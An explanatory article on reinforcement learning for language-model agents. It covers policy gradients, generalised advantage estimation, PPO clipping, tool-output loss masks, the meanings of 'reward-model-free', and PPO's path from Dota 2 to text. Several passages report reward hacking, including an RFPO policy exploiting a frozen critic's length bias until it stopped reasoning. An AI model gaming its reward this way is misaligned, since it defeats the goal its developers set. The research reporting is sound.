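# Training language-model agents with and without a learned reward model: how actor-critic methods and PPO were adapted

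## Policies, rewards, critics and the PPO update

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that led to high scores more probable. Researchers developed most of these methods on games and simulated robots. They now also use them to train language-model agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading their output.

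Any such training run needs a source of reward, such as human judgement, a learned network or a test suite, and a way to turn that reward into a training signal for each action. The two are easy to confuse. The tools below provide only the training signal and take the reward as a given number.

Consider an agent that has to answer a factual question. It writes a search query, gets a list of results, and opens one of the pages to get its text. Then it writes an answer, and a program compares the answer with the correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In this example the answer is right, so the program returns 1.

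The *state* $s_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, here the question plus everything it has written and received so far. The *action* $a_t$ is what it does next. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the question to the answer. The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The example's only reward is a 1 at the end, so the return from each of its three steps is 1. Many robotics problems use a discount factor $\gamma$ to shrink later rewards at each step, but *Lecture 3* of Lambert's course on training language models after pretraining gives 1 as the typical value for text, which means no discounting.

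### The policy gradient

Training should raise the average reward over the episodes that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the current weights. The obvious plan is to compute the slope of $J$ with respect to the weights and climb. But the sum runs over every possible episode, and the reward itself may have no slope at all: nobody can differentiate a string match. The way round this is an identity from school calculus, $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which gives

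$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so a sample of episodes can estimate it. What remains is $\log p_\theta(\tau)$. The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. The rest have zero gradient and drop out:

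$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

For each action the agent took, the policy gradient uses $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it. Training needs no model of how the search engine works.

Williams (1992) defined the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, for small networks of random units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that its average update never points away from the gradient of expected reward and, with one learning rate for all weights, points exactly along it. The paper also gives an episodic version in which all steps share a single reward that arrives at the end. An agent with one pass-or-fail check at the end closely fits this case. Sutton,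 McAllester and colleagues (1999) developed the approach further in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, giving the policy its own function approximator instead of deriving the policy from estimated values.

REINFORCE's weakness is that its gradient estimates are noisy. If every episode earns a reward between 0.7 and 0.9, the update raises the probability of every sampled action, good or bad, and it takes a great many samples to distinguish the two. Williams's rule already included a remedy, which is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, and weight each action by $R-b$.

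A small example shows how much a baseline can reduce the noise in policy updates. A policy chooses between queries A and B with equal probability, and increasing its single weight makes A more likely and B less likely. The log-probability gradient is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. A always earns a reward of 0.9, and B always earns 0.7. Without a baseline, an episode with A gives an update of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and an episode with B gives $0.7 \times (-0.5) = -0.35$. The average, 0.05, is the true gradient, but the individual updates fall far to either side of it. With a baseline of 0.8, A gives $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ and B gives $-0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.05$, so the average is unchanged and the updates no longer vary.

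Real tasks never cancel so neatly, but the average stays put for any baseline that does not depend on the action chosen. The baseline contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Williams required the same independence. He had no theory for telling a good baseline from a bad one, and reported only a general belief that baselines based on past rewards helped.

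### Critics, advantages and temporal-difference errors

A single average is a crude baseline for an agent in the middle of a task. After a good search, success is likelier than it was before, and the baseline ought to know that. The quantity to subtract is the *value* of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from there on if the policy carries on as it is. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state. The *advantage*

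$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

is then how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation.

The true values are unknown, so a second network, called the *critic* or value network, learns to predict them. Methods that train a critic alongside the policy (the *actor*) are called actor-critic methods. The idea is older than REINFORCE; Williams cited actor-critic work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson from 1983. Training the critic is ordinary regression. In the version that *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for language models, the critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and a target, commonly the return that the episode produced. For the successful search episode, that target is 1 at every step.

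Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 when the agent has only the question, 0.7 once the search results are in, and 0.6 once the agent has the text of the page. Each change in the forecast is itself a piece of evidence about the action in between. The *temporal-difference error* measures it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward just received, plus the critic's new forecast discounted by $\gamma$, minus its old forecast. With $\gamma=1$, the error for the search step is $0+0.7-0.4=0.3$. For the reading step it is $0+0.6-0.7=-0.1$, because the critic's forecast was lower after the page than after the list of results. For the answer it is $1+0-0.6=0.4$, because the episode ends there and the value after the end is zero.

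There are now two candidates for the advantage of the search. One is the error 0.3, which trusts the critic's second forecast as a stand-in for everything that happened later. Using the critic's own later predictions in place of the reward obtained is *bootstrapping*. The other is the actual return minus the first forecast, $1-0.4=0.6$, which uses the critic as a baseline and nothing more. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, joined the two with one dial, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

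$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

This is *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE. When $\lambda=0$, the estimate is just the first error. When $\lambda=1$ and there is no discounting, the estimate is the sum of the errors. The intermediate forecasts cancel in that sum, leaving the return minus $V(s_t)$.

| Action | Critic's value before it | Temporal-difference error | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
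|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Read | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The choice of $\lambda$ determines whether the update makes the reading step more or less probable. At $\lambda=1$ the step becomes more probable because the episode ended well, while at $\lambda=0$ it becomes less probable because the critic's forecast fell.

If the critic is accurate, the estimates at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ are both correct on average. A value of 0.6 after reading means that 60% of attempts from that point succeed. At $\lambda=1$, the reading step therefore gets $1-0.7=0.3$ in 60% of episodes and $0-0.7=-0.7$ in the other 40%, which averages $-0.1$. At $\lambda=0$, it gets $0.6-0.7=-0.1$ in every episode, so there is no noise to average out. But if the true success rate after reading is 0.8 and the critic still gives 0.6, the estimate at $\lambda=1$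 averages $0.8\times0.3-0.2\times0.7=+0.1$, which is correct, while the estimate at $\lambda=0$ stays at $-0.1$. More episodes do not correct it until the critic improves.

This is a trade-off between variance and bias. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous because more samples can reduce variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy however many samples there are. In GAE, a discount below 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, while $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. In the researchers' experiments with simulated walking robots, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best, and $\lambda=0$ did badly. At $\lambda=0.95$, the three advantages in the example are about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.40, close to their values at $\lambda=1$ because the episode is short.

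The 2015 algorithm computes the advantages with the old critic and updates the critic afterwards. If the critic were updated first and fitted the new episodes perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient is valid for the policy that produced the episodes. Take one step, and the policy is a slightly different one, for which the old episodes are no longer a fair sample. Episodes are expensive, though, and it is tempting to take several steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. Their answer, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, begins by weighting each action with the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

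$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions. It starts at 1 and drifts as training on the batch proceeds. PPO then removes the incentive to let it drift far:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t \hat A_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ clipped to the interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$, so a value outside the interval is replaced by the nearer endpoint. With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, the interval is $[0.8, 1.2]$.

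Suppose the old policy gave the search query, which has an advantage of 0.6, a probability of 0.20, and after a few gradient steps that probability is 0.22. The ratio is 1.1, which is inside the band, so clipping has no effect and the clipped and unclipped terms both equal $1.1\times0.6=0.66$. Raising the probability further would increase the objective, so the gradient still points in that direction.

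A few steps later the probability has reached 0.26 and the ratio 1.3. The raw term is now $1.3\times0.6=0.78$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times0.6=0.72$. The minimum is 0.72, and it stays the same for any ratio above 1.2. Its gradient there is zero, so this action stops contributing to the update.

Taking the minimum of the raw and clipped terms matters when the advantage is negative and the ratio has risen. Suppose the reading step has its $\lambda=0$ advantage of $-0.1$, but its ratio still climbs to 1.3, which can happen because every action shares the same weights. The raw term is $-0.13$ and the clipped term is $-0.12$, so the minimum selects the raw term, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient that would move the ratio further in the direction the advantage favors, but never the gradient that corrects a move in the wrong direction.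 The ratio can still leave the clipping band because of updates from other actions in the batch.

In each PPO iteration, the current policy collects a batch of data, the critic is used to compute advantages, and the policy is updated with several passes of gradient steps over the batch. The updated policy then becomes the "old" policy for the next iteration. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 when clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.76 with $\epsilon=0.1$, and 0.70 with $\epsilon=0.3$. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was $-0.39$. The best alternative to clipping, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, scored 0.74. These policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the test shows that some restraint is necessary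 but gives little evidence about which kind suits a language model.

Lambert warns against confusing PPO's old policy with the *reference model*, an easy mistake in text training. The old policy, used in PPO's ratio, is the one that produced the current batch, so it changes with every batch. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. It is used to compute a *KL penalty*, which is separate from the ratio and grows as the trained policy's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.

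### The token or the turn as the action

So far, "action" has meant a whole move, such as writing a query. But a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and PPO can treat either a whole move or a single token as an action.

When each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the policy is the model's ordinary next-token distribution. Within one output, the transition just appends the token. When each *turn* (one complete model output) is an action, the state is the whole history up to the start of the turn, and the transition is whatever the tool or the user sends back. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that a single-turn task then becomes a contextual bandit, with one decision, one reward and no later state to plan for. A multi-turn task remains a sequential problem. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement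 Learning* (2025) and Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) both model it as partially observed, which it often is, because the tool's replies reveal only part of the state of the file system or website and the policy must act on the history it has seen.

It is the same network either way. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=\prod_i \pi_\theta(a_{t,i}\mid s_t,a_{t,<i}),$$

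and so the gradient of the turn's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If every token in a turn carries the turn's advantage, the plain policy gradient comes out identical in both descriptions, a point that Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove along the way.

The token-level temporal-difference errors also add up to the turn-level error. Suppose a search query is three tokens long, and the critic's forecast goes from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.65 as the agent writes it, then to 0.70 when the results arrive. The token errors are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to the turn's error of 0.30 because the intermediate forecasts cancel. A token-level critic divides credit more finely, but this division is only as reliable as its mid-sentence forecasts. Ren and colleagues found that the critic's values varied relatively little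 within turns in one search agent's training run, where differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within an episode.

The two descriptions differ in how $\lambda$ and the clip work. GAE multiplies by $\lambda$ once per action. With $\lambda=0.95$ and the turn as the action, the error at the final answer counts toward the search's advantage with a weight of $0.95^2$, about 0.90. With the token as the action and 300 tokens of the agent's own text in between, the weight is $0.95^{300}$, about two ten-millionths. The same $\lambda$ therefore hardly bootstraps when the action is a turn but relies almost entirely on the critic when the action is a token, which is one reason critics do poorly on long text. This difference matters in practice, since Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up whose agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.

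Clipping has a similar problem of scale. If each of a turn's 100 tokens becomes 1% more probable, every token ratio is 1.01, well inside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But the turn's ratio is the product of the token ratios, $1.01^{100}$ or about 2.7, which is far outside that range. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes advantages and clips by turn, and mentions taking the geometric mean of the token ratios to stabilize the turn's ratio. Here that gives 1.01 instead of 2.7.

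Neither description is uniquely correct. Much existing code treats each token as an action because it was developed from code for single-answer training. Such code can still handle a reward for a whole turn by assigning it to one token. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* assigns it to the token that ends the turn.

### Why tool outputs receive no gradient

An agent's episode is one long string of tokens, only some of which the agent wrote. The string contains the agent's query and answer, along with the search results and page text it received. All of these tokens have the same form in the training code, and the model can assign a probability to any of them.

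The environment's terms drop out of the policy gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. Text returned by a tool, such as a search engine's reply, comes from the environment. It therefore belongs in the state, where every later action can depend on it, but not in the gradient's sum over actions. Programmers enforce this with a *loss mask*, a list with a one for each token in the episode that the policy generated and a zero for each token that came from outside.

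Without the mask, training would raise the probability the model assigns to a retrieved page after a successful episode and lower it after a failed one, though neither change is related to searching well.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the mask by using PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, once with the mask and once without. The average share of exactly correct answers over seven question sets was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without, and the masked version scored higher on all seven. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained agents with a simulated search engine, found a much smaller difference in a 3-billion-parameter model. Its averages were 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without, and the scores were equal on two of the seven sets. In both papers, the average was higher with the mask, which is consistent with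 theory. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the set-up, but two comparisons are too few to show which parts of the set-up matter.

Jin and colleagues apply the mask to the KL penalty as well as the main objective. They also divide the loss by the number of generated tokens, rather than the length of the whole string, so that a long web page does not shrink the update. In the formulation of Ren and colleagues, the critic's forecast at the last token of a turn is followed by its forecast at the start of the next turn, after the tool has replied. This is how the results list could raise the value to 0.7 in the example and the search could get the credit.

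A zero in the mask removes the prediction of the tool's text from the loss, but the text still influences learning. The probability of each token in the answer depends on how the network processed the page, and the gradient from the answer runs back through that processing, so the agent can learn to read pages better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask piece by piece during the episode and never reconstructing it afterwards. It also recommends having the program halt if the mask and the token list differ in length or if no generated token reaches the loss.

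## What "reward-model-free" does and does not mean

The update rules above need one number for each episode and work the same way whatever produced it. A developer can therefore drop one learned part of the set-up and keep another. The terms for doing this ("reward-free", "critic-free", "label-free" and "model-free") refer to different things, though they sound similar. For instance, PPO with human feedback has both a reward model and a critic but is still model-free.

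### Reward models, critics and models of the environment

*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) counts four models that a PPO run with human feedback typically keeps in memory: the policy, the critic, the frozen reference model and the reward model. A reward model is a learned network that scores outputs, usually after training on human comparisons. It is easy to confuse with the critic because both read text and return a number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, and uses the critic's prediction only as a baseline to subtract from that score. Replacing the critic with a cruder baseline therefore makes the updates noisier but leaves the goal of training unchanged, while replacing the reward model with something else changes that goal.

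Doing without a reward model spares the developer a round of human comparisons and a separate training stage, while doing without a critic mostly saves memory. *What Broke & Why* puts that saving at close to half of the run's total memory. The critic uses so much because it is a second full-size network and, unlike a frozen reward model, needs its own optimizer state (the extra numbers that the training algorithm stores for every weight).

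In the older term "model-free", "model" means a model of the environment, a function that predicts the next state and the reward for a given action. Model-based methods use these predictions to plan ahead or as training data. Model-free methods, such as PPO, learn from sampled actions and their results. PPO is still model-free when it uses a reward model. Although the reward model predicts rewards, as an environment model does, PPO never plans with it and uses its score as it would use a score from a person. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, accordingly describes the reward model as "a proxy for the environment".

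The term "model-free" is even odder when applied to text generation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that transitions within a single output are deterministic. Half of a perfect environment model is therefore available without any learning, but PPO does not plan with it. A tool's reply is not predictable in this way. ZeroSearch's simulated search engine is a model of the environment in the older sense, even though ZeroSearch updates the policy in the ordinary way.

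Pan and colleagues and *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) both use "model-based" for any reward that comes from a learned network. One of the survey's examples is WebRL, which trains web agents by using a reward model to score whole episodes and an actor-critic algorithm to update the policy. WebRL's reward is "model-based" in this sense, but using a reward model does not make the policy update model-based in the older sense.

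### "Reward-based" and "reward-free"

The terms *reward-based* and *reward-free* come from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). A reward-based method first trains a reward model on preference data, then optimises the policy against it with an actor-critic algorithm such as PPO. A reward-free method trains the policy directly on the preference data, without explicitly using a reward function. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

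Under this definition, reward-based methods have both a reward model and a critic, while DPO has neither. That fairly described common practice in 2024, but it leaves no obvious place for a method that has only one of them. Xu and colleagues mention such a method when they write that, where a ground-truth reward exists, reward modelling is unnecessary and PPO can optimise the true reward. In that case PPO is still reward-based and has a critic, but it has no reward model.

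Later usage has changed to account for this. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) keeps the two terms but counts any method with an explicit reward model or function as reward-based. It classes PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which uses the average reward of several attempts at one task as the baseline) as reward-based, and DPO and the related method SimPO as reward-free. The 2025 agent survey makes nearly the same distinction with plainer names, "reward-function-based" and "preference-alignment-based". "Reward-free" in this sense means that no step of training computes an explicit reward for an output. A method without a reward model is not necessarily reward-free, since PPO can get its rewards from a test suite.

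Whether a method has a critic is separate from whether it has a reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) sorts algorithms into critic-based ones, such as PPO, and critic-free ones, such as GRPO, and counts both as learning from fresh episodes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what is being maximised, from the optimiser, which determines how to estimate advantages and how far the policy may move in one update.

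### Reward source and baseline side by side

The table below lists reward sources in rows and baselines in columns. A *verifier* is a program or fixed check, such as a test suite, that scores an outcome without a learned model. A *judge* is a general language model instructed to grade outputs. A group average covers several attempts at the same task, while a batch average covers attempts at many tasks.

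| Source of the reward | Critic | Group average | Batch average | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | PPO with human feedback; WebRL | GRPO with a reward model | REINFORCE with an average baseline | Plain REINFORCE |
| Preference pairs used directly | – | – | – | DPO, SimPO |
| Verifier | PPO with a verifier | GRPO with a verifier | REINFORCE with an average baseline | Plain REINFORCE |
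| Language-model judge | PPO with a judge | GRPO with a judge | REINFORCE with an average baseline | Plain REINFORCE |

The row for preference pairs is nearly empty because DPO computes no reward for individual outputs, so there is nothing to subtract a baseline from. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) accordingly describes DPO as bypassing the separate reward model and eliminating the critic. GRPO with a verifier also uses neither, but omitting the reward model and omitting the critic are separate decisions, so a developer could add either one without the other.

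The other rows allow any combination. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, compares PPO with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The four columns are not a complete list either. ReMax, one of the methods in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the reward of a single "greedy" response as its baseline. The policy produces this response by always choosing the most likely next token.

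GRPO is the method people most often misclassify. Pan and colleagues write that it extends PPO by "omitting the value network and reward model" and using a rule-based reward function instead of the reward model. GRPO itself omits only the value network. Their own formula for the advantage uses a reward $r_i$ for each attempt, which can come from any source. Suppose a verifier gives four attempts at a question rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group average is 0.5, and the differences from it are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. If a reward model instead gives the same attempts 2.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2, the average is 1.0 and the differences are 1.1, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.2. In both cases, GRPO then rescales the differences, and the rest of the update is the same.

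The mistake probably comes from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, whose training used rules to reward accuracy and format. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of that company's models, states that GRPO abandons the value model and "substitutes it with accuracy reward and format reward", which wrongly implies that PPO has no reward. The same survey later says that a reward model scores the outputs. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes the opposite mistake by tying PPO's usual advantage estimate to both a trained reward model and a critic, although of the two it needs only the critic. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) correctly describes GRPO as having no value model and using a reward model to score each output in the group.

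*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) recommends GRPO for learned or noisy reward models, arguing that normalising within a group reduces the effect of scale and bias in the scores. This is true of errors that the whole group shares, such as when a reward model scores every answer on some topic too high. But subtracting the group's mean score does not remove errors that favour one answer over another, such as a bias towards longer answers.

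### DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate reward model, but its theory rests on a formula that recovers a reward from the trained policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The term $C(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. If $\beta=0.1$ and the trained policy assigns a response four times the probability that the reference model does, the implicit reward is $0.1\times\ln 4\approx0.14$. If the policy assigns it half the reference model's probability, the implicit reward is about −0.07.

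These numbers are usable. *RM-Bench* uses them to evaluate DPO-trained models as reward models. Pan and colleagues describe a method, Reinforced Token Optimization, that first trains a model with DPO and then uses it to supply a reward for every token in a PPO run. Nobody would say that the DPO stage has a reward model, but in the PPO stage the same network, with the same weights, is one. So "reward-model-free" has to describe a training run in which no learned network scores outputs. Whether some network could be made to yield a score is too weak a test for a reward model, because every DPO policy would pass it.

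Dropping the separate reward model does not get rid of its errors either. Xu and colleagues proved that, for idealised versions of both methods, any policy PPO reaches by exploiting a reward model trained on a set of preferences also minimises DPO's loss on that set.

### A judge with a written rubric

Suppose a developer writes a rubric ("cites at least two sources", "answers the question that was asked") and has a language model grade each episode against it. Researchers disagree on what to call this grader. Yang and colleagues call it a "verifier" and give it a different symbol from the learned reward model. Pan and colleagues class it as a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment instead of returning only a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also count prompted judges as generative reward models, and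 note that people often call reward models in general "verifier models".

The disagreement arises because "reward-model-free" can mean that the developer trains no reward model or that no learned network produces the scores. These properties usually go together, but a run scored by a judge model with a rubric has only the first. It needs no reward-modelling stage or preference data, but it is still open to reward hacking (obtaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend), because the policy can discover outputs that the judge overrates. Although the rubric's text is fixed, the judge does not apply it as a fixed check like a test suite. The risk of reward hacking matters more for what the policy ends up learning than whether the developer trained the scorer, so the table puts judges and verifiers in separate rows. A rubric item that a program can check, such as a count of citations,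 belongs with the verifiers.

The same goes for "label-free" rewards. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores a response by the average log-probability that a second language model assigns to its tokens, and feeds that score into an otherwise unchanged GRPO. The method requires no human labels, reference answers or training of the scorer, but it still requires the scorer itself. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons across four model families, as judged by another language model. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the gain at the lower end of that range is very small.

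### A frozen critic as the only reward

Reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), from *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is the hardest case for any definition of "reward-model-free". It begins with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, where a verifier supplies the reward. With no discounting and $\lambda=1$, the critic's prediction approximates the probability that the attempt will succeed. At the last token, the critic predicts only whether the answer is right, which is what a reward model does.

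RFPO freezes this critic and removes the verifier. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the critic's length-corrected value at the last token exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The critic's predictions at earlier tokens serve as the baseline.

In the earlier search agent example, the values before the three steps were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. If the critic scores the finished episode at 0.8 and that clears the threshold, the reward is 1 and the advantages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as when a program checked the answer. A wrong answer that the critic overrated would produce the same advantages, whereas a verifier would have returned 0 and made all three negative.

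"Reward-free" here means that no outside label enters the loop. RFPO is reward-based in Xu and colleagues' sense because it computes an explicit reward for every attempt, so it belongs in the table's top left cell with PPO from human feedback. One network serves as both critic and reward model. For networks that score single steps, Liu and colleagues distinguish value models from reward models by what the training labels mean. A value model's labels represent a step's expected contribution to the final answer, while a reward model's labels represent the step's local correctness. RFPO shows that the labels alone are not enough to classify a network, since its network is trained as a critic but used as a reward model.

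The critic also has a reward model's weaknesses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and effectively stopped reasoning. With a partial correction for length and no threshold, accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with a verifier, and then fell as the policy exploited the remaining bias. The threshold prevents this because raising a score further above it adds no reward. Li and colleagues fitted the threshold and the length correction on 512 attempts with known outcomes, and the resulting rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of them.

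With the threshold in place, RFPO averaged 41.1% over four test sets after 300 steps. From the same starting policy, PPO with a verifier averaged 41.8%, and a run that drew its reward from the verifier for a random half of the attempts averaged 41.3%. The authors call this parity. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so none of the runs improved on it by more than 1.8 percentage points, and the comparison covers only one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning. The results are better evidence that a frozen critic can keep training stable than that it can replace a verifier when the policy still has much to learn.

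The critic can score an attempt that never reached an answer. When Li and colleagues capped training responses at 4,096 tokens, about half of each batch stayed unfinished. RFPO then averaged 47.6% on validation problems and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO with a verifier under the same cap averaged 46.6% and used 327. PPO with a 5,120-token cap did better than both, at 48.3%, but used 388 GPU-hours. The critic was unreliable with a cap of 1,024 tokens, when hardly any attempt finished and only 21% of the attempts it approved were correct. RFPO's 264 GPU-hours also exclude training the critic, which took 800 steps of ordinary PPO and about 560,000 attempts labeled by the verifier.

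## How PPO was carried over from games to text

Researchers first used PPO on simulated robots and video games, where a simulator could produce as much experience as the budget allowed. The policy and critic were small networks that started from random weights. Rewards came every few moments, either from the game itself or from a hand-written list of reward terms, and a discount factor meant the critic did not have to predict the distant future. Almost none of this is true of a language model trained on human judgement, and most of the changes to PPO follow from these differences.

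### PPO in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, had all of these advantages on a very large scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes in which the agent acts on every fourth frame. An episode therefore has about 20,000 steps, compared with the usual 80 moves in chess. OpenAI ran the games on 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs and trained on batches of one to three million steps. The network was small by comparison, with about 159 million parameters, and the policy and critic were two sets of outputs on one shared core.

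Winning earned a reward of 5, but only once per game. Team members who knew Dota therefore wrote a list of smaller rewards at the start of the project: 0.006 for each unit of gold, 0.002 for each experience point, −1 for dying, 2.25 for destroying an outer tower, and so on. In a small experiment that rewarded only the final result, the agent needed far more experience but still reached a modest level of play, consistently beating a hand-coded opponent.

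Discounting also focused early training on near-term rewards. Berner and colleagues express the discount as a horizon, $H=T/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds of game time per step. A reward $H$ seconds away is weighted at about 37% of its full value. They began with a horizon of 60 seconds and raised it to 840 as the agent improved. A victory 45 minutes away has a weight of about $e^{-45}$, effectively zero, at 60 seconds and about 4% at 840 seconds. For most of each game, the early agent was therefore learning from rewards for gold and towers. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage of an action also drew mainly on the next 20 steps or so, less than three seconds of play, and relied on the critic's estimates for later rewards. This made training depend heavily on the critic, but frequent rewards constantly corrected its estimates.

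The length of the games caused a problem with *policy lag*, the number of updates made to the policy since the version that played the game. At first, the machines playing the games sent data only after a game ended. By then the data could be thousands of gradient steps old, and the resulting updates were often useless or destructive. The final system sent data in pieces of 256 game steps. In tests early in training, a lag of about eight published versions of the weights slowed learning markedly, and using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

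### Starting from a pretrained policy

Four OpenAI projects adapted PPO to text between 2019 and 2022. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) focused on summaries. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained a model to answer questions with a web browser. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) produced InstructGPT, a general assistant.

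All four began with a pretrained language model. OpenAI Five could start from random play because random play sometimes picks up gold, but random sequences of tokens are all noise, and no score would usefully distinguish one from another. Pretraining alone was not always enough. It had not taught the model the command format of a text browser, so Nakano and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate about 6,000 recorded human demonstrations.

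Training can also damage a good starting policy. OpenAI Five's policy and critic shared a core, but Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic a separate network, because early updates to a shared critic partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining.

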